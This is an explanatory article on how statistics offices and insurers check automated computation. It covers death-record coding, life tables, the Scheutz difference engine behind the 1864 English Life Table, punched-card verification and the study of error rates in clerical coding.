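# Human checking and accountability for automated computation in official statistics and insurance

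## What statistics offices and insurers hand to machines, and where errors enter

Statistics offices and insurers both turn large numbers of records about people into a few figures that others rely on. They have used machines to do calculations since the 1850s, but people still check the results, adjust the machines and take responsibility when a figure is wrong.

Official statistics are figures that a government body produces under a legal or professional duty of accuracy and impartiality, such as the population count, the unemployment rate or the number of deaths from heart disease. *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, a United Nations General Assembly resolution of January 2014, includes impartiality in its first principle. Insurers have different obligations, to pay claims and stay solvent, but much of their arithmetic is the same, and the life table is the clearest example.

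### The life table

A life table shows, for each age, how many of a starting group survive and how many die. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, start with 100,000 imaginary births and apply the death rates of a single year, 2024, to the whole of their lives. Everything rests on one column, the probability of dying between one birthday and the next, written q<sub>x</sub> for age x. If l<sub>x</sub> people are alive at age x, the number who reach the next birthday is:

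l<sub>x+1</sub> = l<sub>x</sub>(1 − q<sub>x</sub>)

Of 100,000 boys, 98,783 reach age 20. Their probability of dying in the following year is 0.001028, so about 102 die before turning 21. The group lives a total of 5,668,761 years after its 20th birthday. Dividing that total by 98,783 gives a life expectancy of 57.4 more years.

An insurer needs the same column. If a policy pays $100,000 when a 20-year-old man dies within the year, the expected claim is $100,000 × 0.001028, or $102.80. The insurer starts with that amount and adds any charge for expenses and profit to set the price. Insurers often use death rates for their own customers, who tend to differ from the general population, but the steps are the same. Either way, each survivor count is calculated from the one before it, so a wrong probability at age 20 also makes the survivor count wrong at every later age.

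### A death record, from certificate to published table

The probabilities come from death records, which begin with a person filling in a form. In England and Wales, a doctor who attended the patient states the cause of death. Since September 2024, a medical examiner who had no part in the patient's care has scrutinised every death that a coroner does not certify, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) guide to mortality statistics.

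ONS's *Death Certification Reform* (2012), a case study of medical examiners' work, found that the underlying cause of death stayed the same after scrutiny in 78% of cases. In 10% it changed to a related cause in the same chapter of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's standard list. In the other 12% it moved to a different chapter. A changed cause doesn't prove that the first doctor was wrong, but these changes suggest that much of the error in cause-of-death figures is already in the record before any software processes it.

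A relative then registers the death. The registrar checks that the certificate has a signature and belongs to the right person, enters the details on a computer and goes through them with the relative, who signs. Registrars have to take some details on trust. They can check whether an age is plausible, but ONS concedes that nobody can verify a stated occupation.

Data capture, which enters the record into the statistics office's system, is now mostly automatic. Register offices send their entries electronically, and ONS software checks for duplicates, misplaced records and gaps in the sequence. Staff contact registrars every week to resolve the problems it finds.

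The next task is coding, which assigns a written answer a number from a standard classification. Software has coded roughly 80% of deaths in England and Wales since 1993. It matches each phrase on the certificate to an ICD code, then applies a set of rules to pick one underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. If the doctor writes "bronchopneumonia" on the top line and "lung cancer" below it as its cause, the general rule picks the lowest completed line, so the death counts as lung cancer. Experienced coders handle deaths that went to an inquest, because coroners write in free text that the software could not code. The National Center for Health Statistics has coded United States deaths since June 2022 with *MedCoder*, which adds machine learning to rules of this kind.

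The next step after coding is editing, which tests records against rules to find impossible or unlikely values. The software compares the dates of birth, death and registration. It also flags conditions that don't fit the person's sex, and suicides at a very young age. If something looks wrong in the yearly file, a coder examines the individual case and amends it if necessary.

Death counts need little estimation, since the office receives a record of nearly every death. Death rates depend more on estimation because they divide deaths by an estimated population. After the 2021 census, ONS recalculated the population for 2012 to 2021 and updated its death rates to match. Statisticians call this a revision, a planned change to a published figure as more data arrive, whereas a correction fixes a mistake.

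Software also builds the published tables. It checks totals and individual cells against known correct figures, and checks that numbers agree across tables. ONS then compares the results with the previous year's, which is a looser test and depends on someone's sense of what change is plausible.

### A survey answer

A survey answer goes through similar steps, with more estimation. The steps have standard names in the *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), a description of statistical production that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes for statistics offices. To illustrate them, suppose a woman in an employment survey describes her job as "I look after patients on a ward" and gives her working week as 400 hours.

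If a respondent replied online, her text is already in the system. If she replied on paper, either a clerk types it in or character-recognition software reads it. Coding her job is harder, because her answer could describe either a nurse or a care assistant. Either a clerk or a program chooses the code, and the program may or may not use machine learning.

The 400 hours should fail an editing rule, since a week has only 168. UNECE separates detecting errors from correcting them. One step flags the value for software or a person to inspect and leaves the data unchanged. A later step replaces the value, often by rule, and marks it as changed. Replacing a missing or rejected value with an estimate is called imputation. Without the mark, later users could not tell reported answers from estimates.

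Software then calculates the weights, using a method statisticians designed in advance. If the survey reached one adult in 500, this woman's answer stands for about 500 people. A wrong job code therefore moves about 500 people from one occupation to another in the published total, whereas a wrong code on a death certificate moves only one death. Finally, the software adds up the weighted answers, and analysts examine the totals before release. They may well send the data back for more processing, which the UNECE model allows at every stage.

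### Three kinds of error

An isolated slip is a mistake in one record that has no connection with the next. The United States census of 1840 had many such slips, and it shows that even a low rate across a whole census can badly distort the figure for a small group. *Capturing the American People* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2018) describes a form with eighty columns, most of them three-eighths of an inch wide, on which enumerators sometimes entered a white person with a mental illness or disability in a column for Black residents. These slips had little effect on the figures for white residents because there were so many of them. But few Black people lived in Maine, and the published figures there made one in fourteen of them "insane or idiotic", against one in 4,310 in Louisiana. Defenders of slavery took this as evidence that freedom caused madness.

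A systematic software fault affects every record that meets certain criteria. In 1999 ONS found that, in some circumstances, its coding software had been miscoding deaths from rheumatic and valvular heart disease as acute rheumatic fever since the software was introduced in 1993. Staff checked every 1998 and 1999 death that mentioned acute rheumatic fever and recoded by hand where necessary, but ONS still tells users to treat the 1993 to 1997 figures for that cause as "highly unreliable". ONS sees consistency as a benefit of automatic coding, and a clerk's mistakes would probably have been more varied. But because the software was consistent, running the records through it again would have reproduced the errors.

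In the remaining kind of error, every record and sum is correct, but the total doesn't measure what readers think it does. Early counts of drug overdose deaths in the United States are an example. NCHS publishes provisional figures while records are still arriving. It publishes final figures only after it has received and reviewed all the records, as *From Numbers to Knowledge* (Vaughn, 2024) explains. For deaths in 2023, *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) found that NCHS had on average 97.3% of all records eight weeks after death, but only 26.1% of those for overdoses, which are often delayed by toxicology tests. An eight-week count is an accurate count of the records received, but reading it as a count of all overdose deaths can make a recent decline look steeper than it was.

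Deaths from assault in England and Wales have a similar problem. A possible homicide gets a temporary code during criminal proceedings, so the number of deaths under the assault codes is initially too low. ONS therefore also publishes a total that includes the temporary code. Finding this gap required knowing how the records arrive, because rechecking the addition would not have revealed it.

### Checking, tuning and answering for errors

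Checking means comparing output with something else, such as a repeat of the work, a rule or an expert's answer, to find errors. Tuning means adjusting a machine, rule, threshold or model after such a comparison, or after later experience has shown how well it did. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain an error, correct it and bear the consequences. An organisation may have one of these in place without the others.

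The 1840 US census shows that errors can be found and the process improved without the published figures being corrected. Edward Jarvis, a physician and statistician, noticed that many Northern towns with "insane" Black residents had, according to the same returns, no Black residents at all. John C. Calhoun, who as Secretary of State was responsible for the census, refused to change the published results and called them "unimpeachable". Ruggles and Magnuson record that the results were allowed to stand. Reformers did change the form for 1850, giving each free person a separate line and cutting the eighty columns to thirteen.

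When an office tunes its coding software, comparing the old and new versions can show how their results differ but not which is more accurate. To measure the effect of a change in its software, ONS coded a sample of 42,413 deaths from 2017 with both versions. The change affected the ICD chapter on infections most, with the new version assigning fewer deaths to it. A drop in that chapter's statistics could therefore come from the new software rather than from progress against infectious disease. To judge accuracy, an office needs a gold standard, meaning answers that experts have agreed on and that it treats as correct.

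UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021) describes "a great weight of responsibility associated with each number" that a statistics office produces. It argues that an office can't adopt whatever technique seems to work and then switch when the results go wrong. This principle leaves open who is accountable when a particular figure is wrong.

### How much error a check leaves

If a share p of items is wrong, and a check finds a share d of those errors, the share still wrong afterwards is:

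p(1 − d)

If 4% of records are wrong (p) and the check finds 70% of them (d), then 4% × 30% = 1.2% of records remain wrong. In a file of 100,000 records, 4,000 are wrong, the check finds 2,800 and 1,200 remain. This optimistically assumes that somebody repairs every error found without introducing new ones.

The share of errors a check catches, d, is hard to estimate. A checker who has found 2,800 errors can't tell from that number whether the file held 4,000 or 2,900. The same check can also have a different d for different kinds of error. A second clerk who repeats the work might catch most isolated slips but miss a fault in the instructions both clerks follow.

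This also limits what a second check can add. If it catches 70% of the errors the first one missed, the remaining error falls from 1.2% to 0.36%. If it misses the same errors as the first, it adds expense but leaves the remaining error at 1.2%.

### The machines, by date

- **1864:** The English Life Table appears. The Scheutz difference engine, a geared machine that builds up tables by repeated addition, helped to produce it.
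- **1890:** The United States census uses Herman Hollerith's punched cards. Clerks punch a card for each person, and electrical machines count the holes.
- **1951:** The US Census Bureau takes delivery of UNIVAC I, an electronic computer.
- **1976:** Ivan Fellegi and David Holt publish a general method for rule-based editing, by which a computer can work out which values to change in a record that breaks the rules.
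- **2019 to 2022:** UNECE runs a project from March 2019 that produces 21 pilot studies of machine learning in official statistics. In June 2022 NCHS begins using it to code causes of death.

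## The difference engine behind the English Life Table of 1864

In 1864 the General Register Office in London, which registered the country's births, deaths and marriages, published the *English Life Table*. William Farr, the office's chief statistician, drew on nearly 6.5 million deaths registered between 1838 and 1854 and on the censuses of 1841 and 1851. The volume had 600 pages of tables because it also gave the value of annuities on one life and on two lives together, for different combinations of age and sex. Insurance companies used it to set premiums, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the machine that calculated part of it, *Scheutz Difference Engine, third model, 1859*.

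The idea for the machine came from the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that in 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two people's separate calculations for a set of astronomical tables. The discrepancies dismayed Babbage, who wished aloud that steam had done the work. The British government spent £17,000 on his difference engine but refused to spend more in 1842, when only part of it had been built.

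Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm publisher, read about the engine and set out to build one with his son Edvard, an engineer. *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* (Merzbach, 1977) follows their machine from a cardboard and wire model to the finished version of 1853, which they showed in London and Paris and then sold to the Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York. Farr tested it while it was in London. He had written to the Registrar General about calculating life tables by machine as early as 1843, and on his recommendation the government agreed in 1857 to pay £1,200 for a second machine. The engineering firm Bryan Donkin and Company delivered it in July 1859, several weeks late and at a loss of £615, according to History of Information's *William Farr Publishes the First Instances of a Printing Calculator*.

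### Building a table by addition

A difference engine can only add, so somebody first has to turn the table into a series of additions. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
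| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

Only the first three squares, 1, 4 and 9, need multiplication. Adding the constant second difference, 2, to the last first difference, 5, gives 7, and 9 + 7 gives the next square, 16. Then 7 + 2 = 9 and 16 + 9 = 25, and the process can continue indefinitely. Cubes have a constant third difference and fourth powers a constant fourth difference, so they need more columns but still only addition.

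The numbers of survivors in a life table don't exactly follow a polynomial (a sum of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on), and neither do logarithms. But a polynomial can come very close over a short enough stretch of the table. A person has to choose the stretch, find the polynomial and work out the starting differences, then repeat this for the next stretch.

Babbage had seen how this labour could be divided in the work of the French mathematician Baron de Prony, who organised the calculation of a huge set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. Five or six distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight others calculated the starting values and later verified the results, and 60 to 80 people who needed only addition and subtraction did the rest. Babbage wanted a machine to replace those 60 to 80 people, but it could not replace the people who set up and checked the work.

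### Adding on wheels and stamping the result

The Scheutz design has 75 number wheels in five rows of fifteen, each showing one digit. The top row holds the value for the current line of the table, and the rows below it hold the first, second, third and fourth differences. As an operator turns a crank, the machine adds the second difference to the first and the fourth to the third simultaneously during the first half of the stroke. During the other half, it adds the new first difference to the value and the new third difference to the second. To calculate squares, the operator sets the value to 1, the first difference to 1 and the second difference to 2. These change to 4, 3 and 2 after one stroke, then to 9, 5 and 2 after the next.

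Carrying is a separate movement. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a stud on it pushes a lever out of place. An upright pillar then travels along the row and moves the next wheel forward by one wherever it meets a displaced lever.

The printing part takes the first eight digits of the top row. Falling weights turn a set of type wheels, stepped cams stop each wheel at the right digit, and the type stamps the number into a strip of papier mâché, from which a printer can cast a metal plate. To round the last printed figure correctly, the operator can shift one cog so that the wheel just after it carries at 5. No clerk copies the numbers and no compositor sets them in type, so two common sources of error disappear. William Gravatt, the engineer who looked after the first machine in London, gave its ordinary speed as 120 numbers an hour.

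### What the operators had to do

Farr described the work in a six-page appendix to the 1864 volume. The machine weighed about half a ton and needed readjusting after the journey from Donkin's factory before it could be used. In 1855 Gravatt had complained that the first machine reached Paris "terribly shaken", on a railway truck without any straw under it.

At the start of each run, an operator set the differences by hand, one wheel at a time, entering negative numbers as complements. In Gravatt's five-figure example, the operator subtracts 67 from 56,789 by adding 99,933. The sum is 156,722, but the machine has no wheel for the leading 1, so it shows the correct answer, 56,722. An operator who set 67 instead of its complement would get a plausible-looking answer that was 134 too high.

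The runs also had to be fairly short. The machine had no room for digits beyond the fifteenth, and the small errors from leaving them out built up with every turn of the crank. Gravatt worked out how many lines, n, it could produce with all four differences in use before the last of m printed figures became unreliable:

n<sup>4</sup> = 48 × 10<sup>15−m</sup>

The machine could run for 148 lines in each direction from the starting point when printing eight figures, or 832 when printing five, before the operator had to enter new differences. A long eight-figure table therefore needed many new entries, and each was another chance to set a wheel wrongly.

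The operators had to check the machine's output as it ran. Parts slipped from time to time, and when this caused an error, someone had to correct the figure and reset the parts. Farr wrote that the machine needed "incessant attention", and that its "arithmetical music" came only with "frequent tuning and skilful handling". In some respects, he wrote, it approached infallibility, but it was "not infallible, except in very skilfull hands". He thought the printing apparatus needed the most improvement.

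When Babbage wanted the machine for the London exhibition of 1862, Farr refused to move it. *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (2019), a history of the surviving pieces of Babbage's engines, quotes Farr's complaint about machines on show: "How can the spectator know whether they will execute genuine work at all?" Farr argued that only real work would show how a machine's errors and costs compared with those of people.

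The appendix also contains an arithmetical error. Farr quotes Donkin's figure of about 4,320 pieces in the machine, made up of 2,054 screws, 364 pieces of chain and 902 other parts, but these add up to 3,320. Repeating the addition reveals the mistake but doesn't show whether the total or one of the counts is wrong.

### A wrong entry and a slipped wheel

Printed tables are harder to check than a list of parts, because they have no total at the bottom. They do have differences. Suppose a finished table of squares gives 5 × 5 as 26 instead of 25, and a checker takes differences four times:

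| Number | Printed value | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | | | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | | |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 0 | |
| 5 | **26** | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 10 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 7 | 49 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 81 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every fourth difference in a correct table of squares is zero, but here the column reads 1, −4, 6, −4, 1. The largest number is two lines below the wrong entry because each difference is written on the lowest line used to calculate it. An error of 10 would give 10, −40, 60, −40, 10, so the checker can tell both where the error is and how big it is.

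The pattern is less clear in a table of rounded figures. Rounding can change each entry by up to half a unit in the last place, and these changes can add up to as much as 8 units in the fourth differences. An error of one unit could therefore go unnoticed, but a wrong digit further to the left would stand out.

A slipped wheel leaves a very different trace. Suppose the machine is calculating squares and the second-difference wheel jumps from 2 to 3 and stays there. Every later stroke adds one unit too many to the first difference, and the first difference passes its growing error to the value:

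| Strokes after the slip | Error in the first difference | Error in the printed value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 |

After n strokes the value is wrong by n(n + 1)/2, or roughly n²/2. Gravatt used the same kind of growth to calculate how long a run could safely be.

Taking differences of the printed table is a poor way to catch this fault. The final error is enormous, but the wrong numbers still form a smooth sequence. The second differences change only once, from 2 to 3, and the fourth differences are zero except for a 1 followed by a −1, which rounding would easily hide.

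Recalculating the last value works much better, because the error grows with every stroke after the slip. If the wheel jumps just after the machine has produced the square of 1, then 100 strokes later it shows 15,251 as the square of 101. Multiplying 101 by itself gives the correct value, 10,201, so the operator knows that the run is bad, although finding the line where it went wrong takes further comparisons.

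This check can miss printing errors. If a type wheel had stamped 26 while the calculating wheels correctly held 25, all the later squares would be right, including the last. A table-maker therefore needs to recalculate the end of the run and also take differences of the printed values. Neither check helps if the original death rates are wrong, since a table calculated from them can still be smooth and correctly added.

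Gravatt also explained that the machine runs backwards if the operator reverses the signs of the first and third differences, and that it can be made to show the differences it started with. If a wheel had slipped during the forward run, the machine would usually not return to the same numbers.

Later table-makers routinely combined these checks. Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, describes how the British Association's tables committee, which he joined in 1938, calculated widely spaced values separately and used an accounting machine to fill in the lines between them. The committee then checked that the machine reproduced each of the separate values, and used higher differences to look for stray errors. Wilkes found that Babbage's circle seem hardly to have used differences beyond the first for checking. They assumed that finding errors meant repeating the calculation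 or, better still, comparing the table with an independently computed one. So Farr's staff may never have looked for the 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 pattern, even though they regularly set fourth differences on the machine.

### Babbage's locks

Babbage wanted his engine to stop when a part slipped, so that nobody would have to find the error afterwards. Swade quotes his boast that it would "calculate rightly or not at all". In his Difference Engine No. 2, designed in the late 1840s, a wedge enters between the teeth of each number wheel at fixed points in the cycle. The wedge pushes the wheel back if it is slightly out of place, and then holds it still. If the wheel is more than 2¼ degrees out, the wedge strikes a tooth and the engine jams.

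That claim was probably too strong. The wedge detects a wheel that has stopped between two digits, but a wheel resting on the wrong digit would presumably pass, so an operator who entered a 3 instead of a 2 would get a wrong table without a jam. The locks would, however, have dealt with many of the small mechanical slips that Farr's operators had to watch for.

The Scheutz machine lacked Babbage's security devices, and History of Information connects this with its need for constant maintenance. The Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz* also calls the machine temperamental for this reason. The Scheutz patent suggested small spring-loaded clicks that would drop between the teeth, but only for running the machine faster, when momentum might carry a wheel too far. At ordinary speed, a machine with a slipped wheel could keep adding and stamping until an operator noticed.

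### The trials in Paris and Albany

Experts in two other countries tried the first Scheutz machine, but neither trial led to its adoption. After the Paris exhibition of 1855, it went to the Paris Observatory for testing in daily work. Urbain Le Verrier, the observatory's director, agreed that it was ingenious and ran regularly, but thought it left too much to the operator and that his own human calculators did at least as well. In 1858 he told the French Academy of Sciences that it did only a fifth of the work needed for a finished table, and did that fifth more slowly than an ordinary human calculator.

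The French journal *Cosmos* answered him with an estimate from Alfred Deacon, who ran a large printing works in London. Sixteen pages of logarithms cost £20 to calculate by hand and £5 to typeset and proofread. With the machine, they would cost £2 to calculate and £4 16s to turn into printing plates, a saving of £18 4s. Deacon assumed that the machine replaced all the hand calculation and that there would be no errors to look for. If Le Verrier was right that it replaced only a fifth, £16 of hand calculation remains and the total rises to £22 16s. The saving is then only £2 4s, not counting the cost of paying someone to watch for slipped wheels.

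The right fraction depends on the table. Gravatt estimated that a five-figure table of logarithms up to 10,000 would take 75 hours to run and only about four hours to prepare, not counting the time to calculate the first few logarithms. He admitted that this was "certainly a very favourable" example.

The experience in Albany was closer to Le Verrier's view. Benjamin Gould, director of the Dudley Observatory, used the machine in 1858 to calculate tables of the orbit of Mars for the American *Nautical Almanac*. The only instructions that came with it were a set of drawings and a letter from Edvard Scheutz. Gould found that the algebra needed to prepare its input took as much time and thought as getting the mechanism to run properly. The machine also miscalculated occasionally, probably because one of the traps, the arms that pass a number from one row of wheels to the next, had failed. Gould's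 staff could easily correct an error once they found it, but they found no way to stop the fault from recurring. The printing mechanism also made occasional mistakes.

Joseph Winlock, who was in charge of the almanac, told the Secretary of the Navy in a report that September that the results so far had not convinced him the machine could compute any considerable part of the almanac more cheaply than the usual methods. He hadn't yet received Gould's full report, but he called the work "a wonderful triumph of ingenuity" and asked for special provision to improve the machine and test it fairly. No such test followed. The observatory's trustees had already dismissed Gould in July, after a quarrel over who should control the institution, and the machine was rarely used again.

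### Twenty-eight pages out of 600

Farr's office gave its machine a longer trial on a much bigger job, but the machine composed only 28 of the 600 pages of tables in full and parts of another 216. Compositors set the remaining 356 by hand. Her Majesty's Stationery Office, which printed the volume, calculated that setting every page by machine would have cost only 10% less than conventional typesetting.

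People have drawn different conclusions from this. History of Information finds that the office gained none of the benefits it had hoped for from mechanising the calculations. Wilkes holds that both Scheutz engines did exactly what their makers designed them to do, but fell out of use because their range was too narrow or they were more trouble than they were worth. Merzbach reports that Farr felt the machine had lived up to expectation. These verdicts can be reconciled, since Farr could be satisfied that skilled people got good tables out of the machine while the Stationery Office could see that it saved very little money.

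Farr invited criticism of the tables from people he called "consummate judges of this kind of work", at home and abroad, rather than treating his own staff's checks as final. The volume had the Registrar General's authority, but it was already in print when these outside experts were asked to criticise it, so any error they found would have reached other readers too.

Criticism after publication could still improve a table. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who was promoting Babbage's engine, counted more than 3,700 errors that publishers had acknowledged in 40 volumes of mathematical tables. Lardner presented this as proof that printed tables were hopelessly unreliable. Swade objects that Lardner ignored how decades of use had gradually removed errors from the older tables. Farr's life table was new and had not yet been corrected through use, so its first users were also among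 its first independent checkers.

The General Register Office soon went back to human calculators working with logarithms and kept that method until it adopted mechanical calculation in 1911.

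## Doing the work twice: card punching and clerical coding

Punched cards mechanized most of the counting in a census, but clerks still had to copy every answer from the form onto a card. The cards for the US census of 1890 had room for 288 holes. An operator put each card in a press, where spring-loaded pins dropped through the holes into small cups of mercury and closed the electrical circuits that moved the counters. A hole in the wrong place also closed a circuit, so punching errors carried through to the count.

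Ruggles and Magnuson report in *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020* that the Census Bureau employed nearly 2,000 keypunch operators for the 1950 census. The punching took more than fourteen months, cost almost $6 million and filled 282 million cards.

### Typing every card again

Verification means checking completed work by repeating or inspecting some or all of it. With punched cards, one operator punched the card from a form, then a second operator put the card into a machine called a verifier and typed the same form again. The verifier compared each keystroke with the holes in the card. If everything matched, it cut a small notch in the card's right edge to show that the card had passed. If something differed, the second operator had to look at the form again and work out which entry was wrong.

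This catches slips because two people seldom make the same one. If each operator mistypes one digit in 1,000, and each of the nine wrong digits is equally likely, the chance that both mistype a digit in the same way is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/9, or one in 9 million. The calculation doesn't hold if something leads both operators to the same mistake. For example, if an enumerator's 7 looks like a 1, both may well type 1, and the card still gets its notch. Some punching errors also reached the tables despite checking, as the misplaced columns of the 1950 census showed.

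A cheaper check is to compare the entries with the form by eye. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, tested this on 38 undergraduates in 2011. The researchers copied 680 entries from 20 paper sheets into a spreadsheet and added errors for the students to find. Students who retyped everything, with the computer highlighting mismatches, left an average of 0.47 wrong entries, while those who compared the screen with the paper by eye left 12.42. A third group, who watched the screen while someone read the paper aloud, left 1.14, but this group had only seven students and its advantage over visual checking was not statistically significant.

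In a larger experiment, 195 students typed the data themselves. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, found that visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking.

Double entry can fail when someone resolves a mismatch between the two entries. In a later test with 412 students, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, double entry was again the most accurate method. But when students using it left errors, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes changing a correct entry to a wrong one. The study suggests having a new person resolve mismatches.

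Outside the laboratory, the gain looks smaller. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers and estimated that 0.29% of entries were wrong after single entry and 0.14% after double entry. Few of these papers set out to compare methods on the same data, and Garza and colleagues warn that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The laboratory experiments are therefore better evidence that retyping works. The pooled figures are more useful for showing how rare typing errors are, which matters when an office decides whether to pay to have everything typed twice.

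### From every card to a sample

To avoid that cost, the Census Bureau turned to checking samples when it processed the 1940 census, as Deming and Geoffrey's *On sample inspection in the processing of census returns* (1941) describes. Factories were already inspecting goods this way. *Single Sampling and Double Inspection Tables* (1941) set out four sets of inspection tables that had cut costs for products used in the Bell System, the American telephone network. W. Edwards Deming also represented the Census Bureau on a wartime committee on quality control standards, under a chairman from Bell Telephone Laboratories, according to the Deming Institute's *Application of Statistical Methods in 1940*.

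The usual method is acceptance sampling. A clerk divides the work into lots, and an inspector checks a sample from each. If the sample has no more than a set number of errors, the office accepts the whole lot. Otherwise somebody checks or redoes all of it.

Sampling does very little to clean a lot that passes. If inspectors look at a share s of the records and repair a share d of the errors they come across, the share of all records still wrong is:

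p(1 − sd)

In the earlier example, where a full check cut the error from 4% to 1.2%, a 10% sample would cut it only to 3.72%. Most of the benefit of sampling therefore has to come from redoing the bad lots and from showing operators what they are doing wrong.

Inspectors also make mistakes of their own. George Minton, a statistician at the Census Bureau, examined the effect of these mistakes on inspection plans in papers of 1969 and 1972. An inspector can miss an error or mark a correct item as wrong. If an inspector catches a share d of the errors and wrongly marks a share f of the correct items, the measured error rate is:

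pd + f(1 − p)

This can be close to the true rate, p, even when the inspector performs badly, because false alarms offset missed errors. That happened in a study of American death records, described below.

### Dependent and independent verification

Coding is harder to check than typing. A factory inspector can measure the diameter of a nut, as Lyberg (1986) points out in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, but the right code for a job title may be a matter of judgement. A checker's judgement can also depend on whether they have seen the first coder's answer.

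In dependent verification, the checker sees it:

1. A production coder reads the written answer and assigns a code.
2. A verifier reads the same answer together with the code.
3. If the verifier thinks the code is right, it stands. If not, the verifier changes it.

In independent verification, the checker doesn't:

1. A production coder assigns a code.
2. One or more other coders code the same answer without seeing the first code, usually on separate forms.
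3. A clerk or computer compares the codes.
4. A rule decides the final code. The majority often wins, and an answer with no majority needs some special treatment.

A common way to save money is to start with two coders and bring in a third only if they disagree, since a third can't change the majority when the first two agree. The United States and Sweden both did this in their 1970 censuses.

Dependent verification is quick and cheap, but verifiers tend to leave wrong codes alone because they are inclined to accept the code they are shown and because changing it takes more work than keeping it. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that a dependent verifier leaves half of the wrong codes unchanged. People shown a computer's suggestion are similarly tempted to accept it.

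The office had tested this in 1967, using records from its 1965 census that verifiers had already checked. Three especially skilled coders each coded a sample independently, and their majority code served as the correct answer. When all three disagreed, an expert decided. The office then compared this answer with the original code and with the code after verification. In one of its four samples, the results for the easiest and hardest items were:

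| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Answers compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before verification | 19 (1.7%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Wrong after verification | 9 (0.8%) | 53 (9.7%) |
| Reduction in errors | 53% | 34% |

Verification was least effective where there were the most errors. Lyberg thinks these figures probably make it look less effective than it was, because a code was counted as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders had also chosen it. Still, verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding and left about two-thirds of the industry errors uncorrected.

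Given these poor results, offices might do better to have their best coders code and their weaker coders check, the reverse of the usual practice. Suppose half the coders get 20% of codes wrong, the other half get 10% wrong, and either group would catch half the errors when checking. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 20% × 50% = 10% of codes end up wrong. Swapping the groups cuts this to 5%. This assumes that weaker coders are as good at spotting errors, which seems optimistic, although Lyberg found that the share caught was fairly stable. Planners proposed the swap for both the 1965 and 1970 censuses, but managers at Statistics Sweden resisted it.

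Some errors can't be fixed by adding a second coder. When Statistics Sweden studied wrong industry codes in its Labour Force Survey, it attributed only about 24% entirely to the coder. Most came from the classification itself or from the aids coders used to apply it. For the 1975 census, the office merged some occupations that people's answers didn't clearly separate, such as chemists and physicists. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in 1970 to almost 8% in 1975, though coders also had fewer items to deal with. Users lost some detail, but much of it had been unreliable.

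### The three-way scheme for US death records

The most thorough test of these methods used death certificates. In the 1970s the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) processed almost 2 million a year. People coded each medical condition by hand, and a computer program then picked the underlying cause of death in about 95% of cases. NCHS had found the program accurate enough to leave without routine verification, but from 1970 it checked the manual codes with three coders.

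Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, describe the procedure:

1. A production coder codes every certificate in a lot of 2,000 to 4,000.
2. Two other coders independently code the same 10% sample of the lot.
3. A computer compares the three sets of codes line by line, and position by position within each line.
4. If at least two coders have the same code in the same position, it becomes the "preferred" code. The third coder is also correct if she has put that code anywhere on the line. Otherwise the computer charges her with an error.
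5. If all three have different codes in a position, or two differ and the third has left it blank, the computer marks the right code as unknown and charges all three with an error.
6. If only one coder has entered a code in a position, the computer leaves it out of the preferred set and charges her with an error.
7. Each coder's error rate is her number of errors divided by the number of preferred codes in the sample.
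8. If the production coder's rate is 5% or less, the lot passes as she coded it. If it is higher, a fourth coder recodes the whole lot, and the computer compares the new codes with those of the two sample coders.

Between July 1974 and March 1975, 472 lots went through this process, and 46 of them had an error rate of 5% or more as measured by the scheme.

A majority can be wrong. Suppose one instruction is to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later one is to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote a third who reads on. Some staff suspected that good coders were being outvoted in this way.

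### Six coders for each certificate

To measure the scheme's accuracy, Harris and French took 30 of the 472 lots and had three more people code each sampled certificate. There were 8,973 certificates, with about three conditions on each.

The first of the extra coders acted as a dependent verifier and saw the production coder's work. The second was an expert who saw the work of the production coder and one sample coder. The third was also an expert but saw nobody else's codes. Four supervisors and two coders with exceptionally good records took turns in the two expert roles. Harris and French treated the independent expert's codes as the best available measure of the truth, after correcting for her mistakes.

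They arrived at four estimates of the production coders' error rate:

| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Independent expert, corrected for her own errors | 4.27% |
| Three-way scheme | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier, adjusted for ambiguous cases | 3.67% |
| Expert settling disagreements between two coders | 3.05% |

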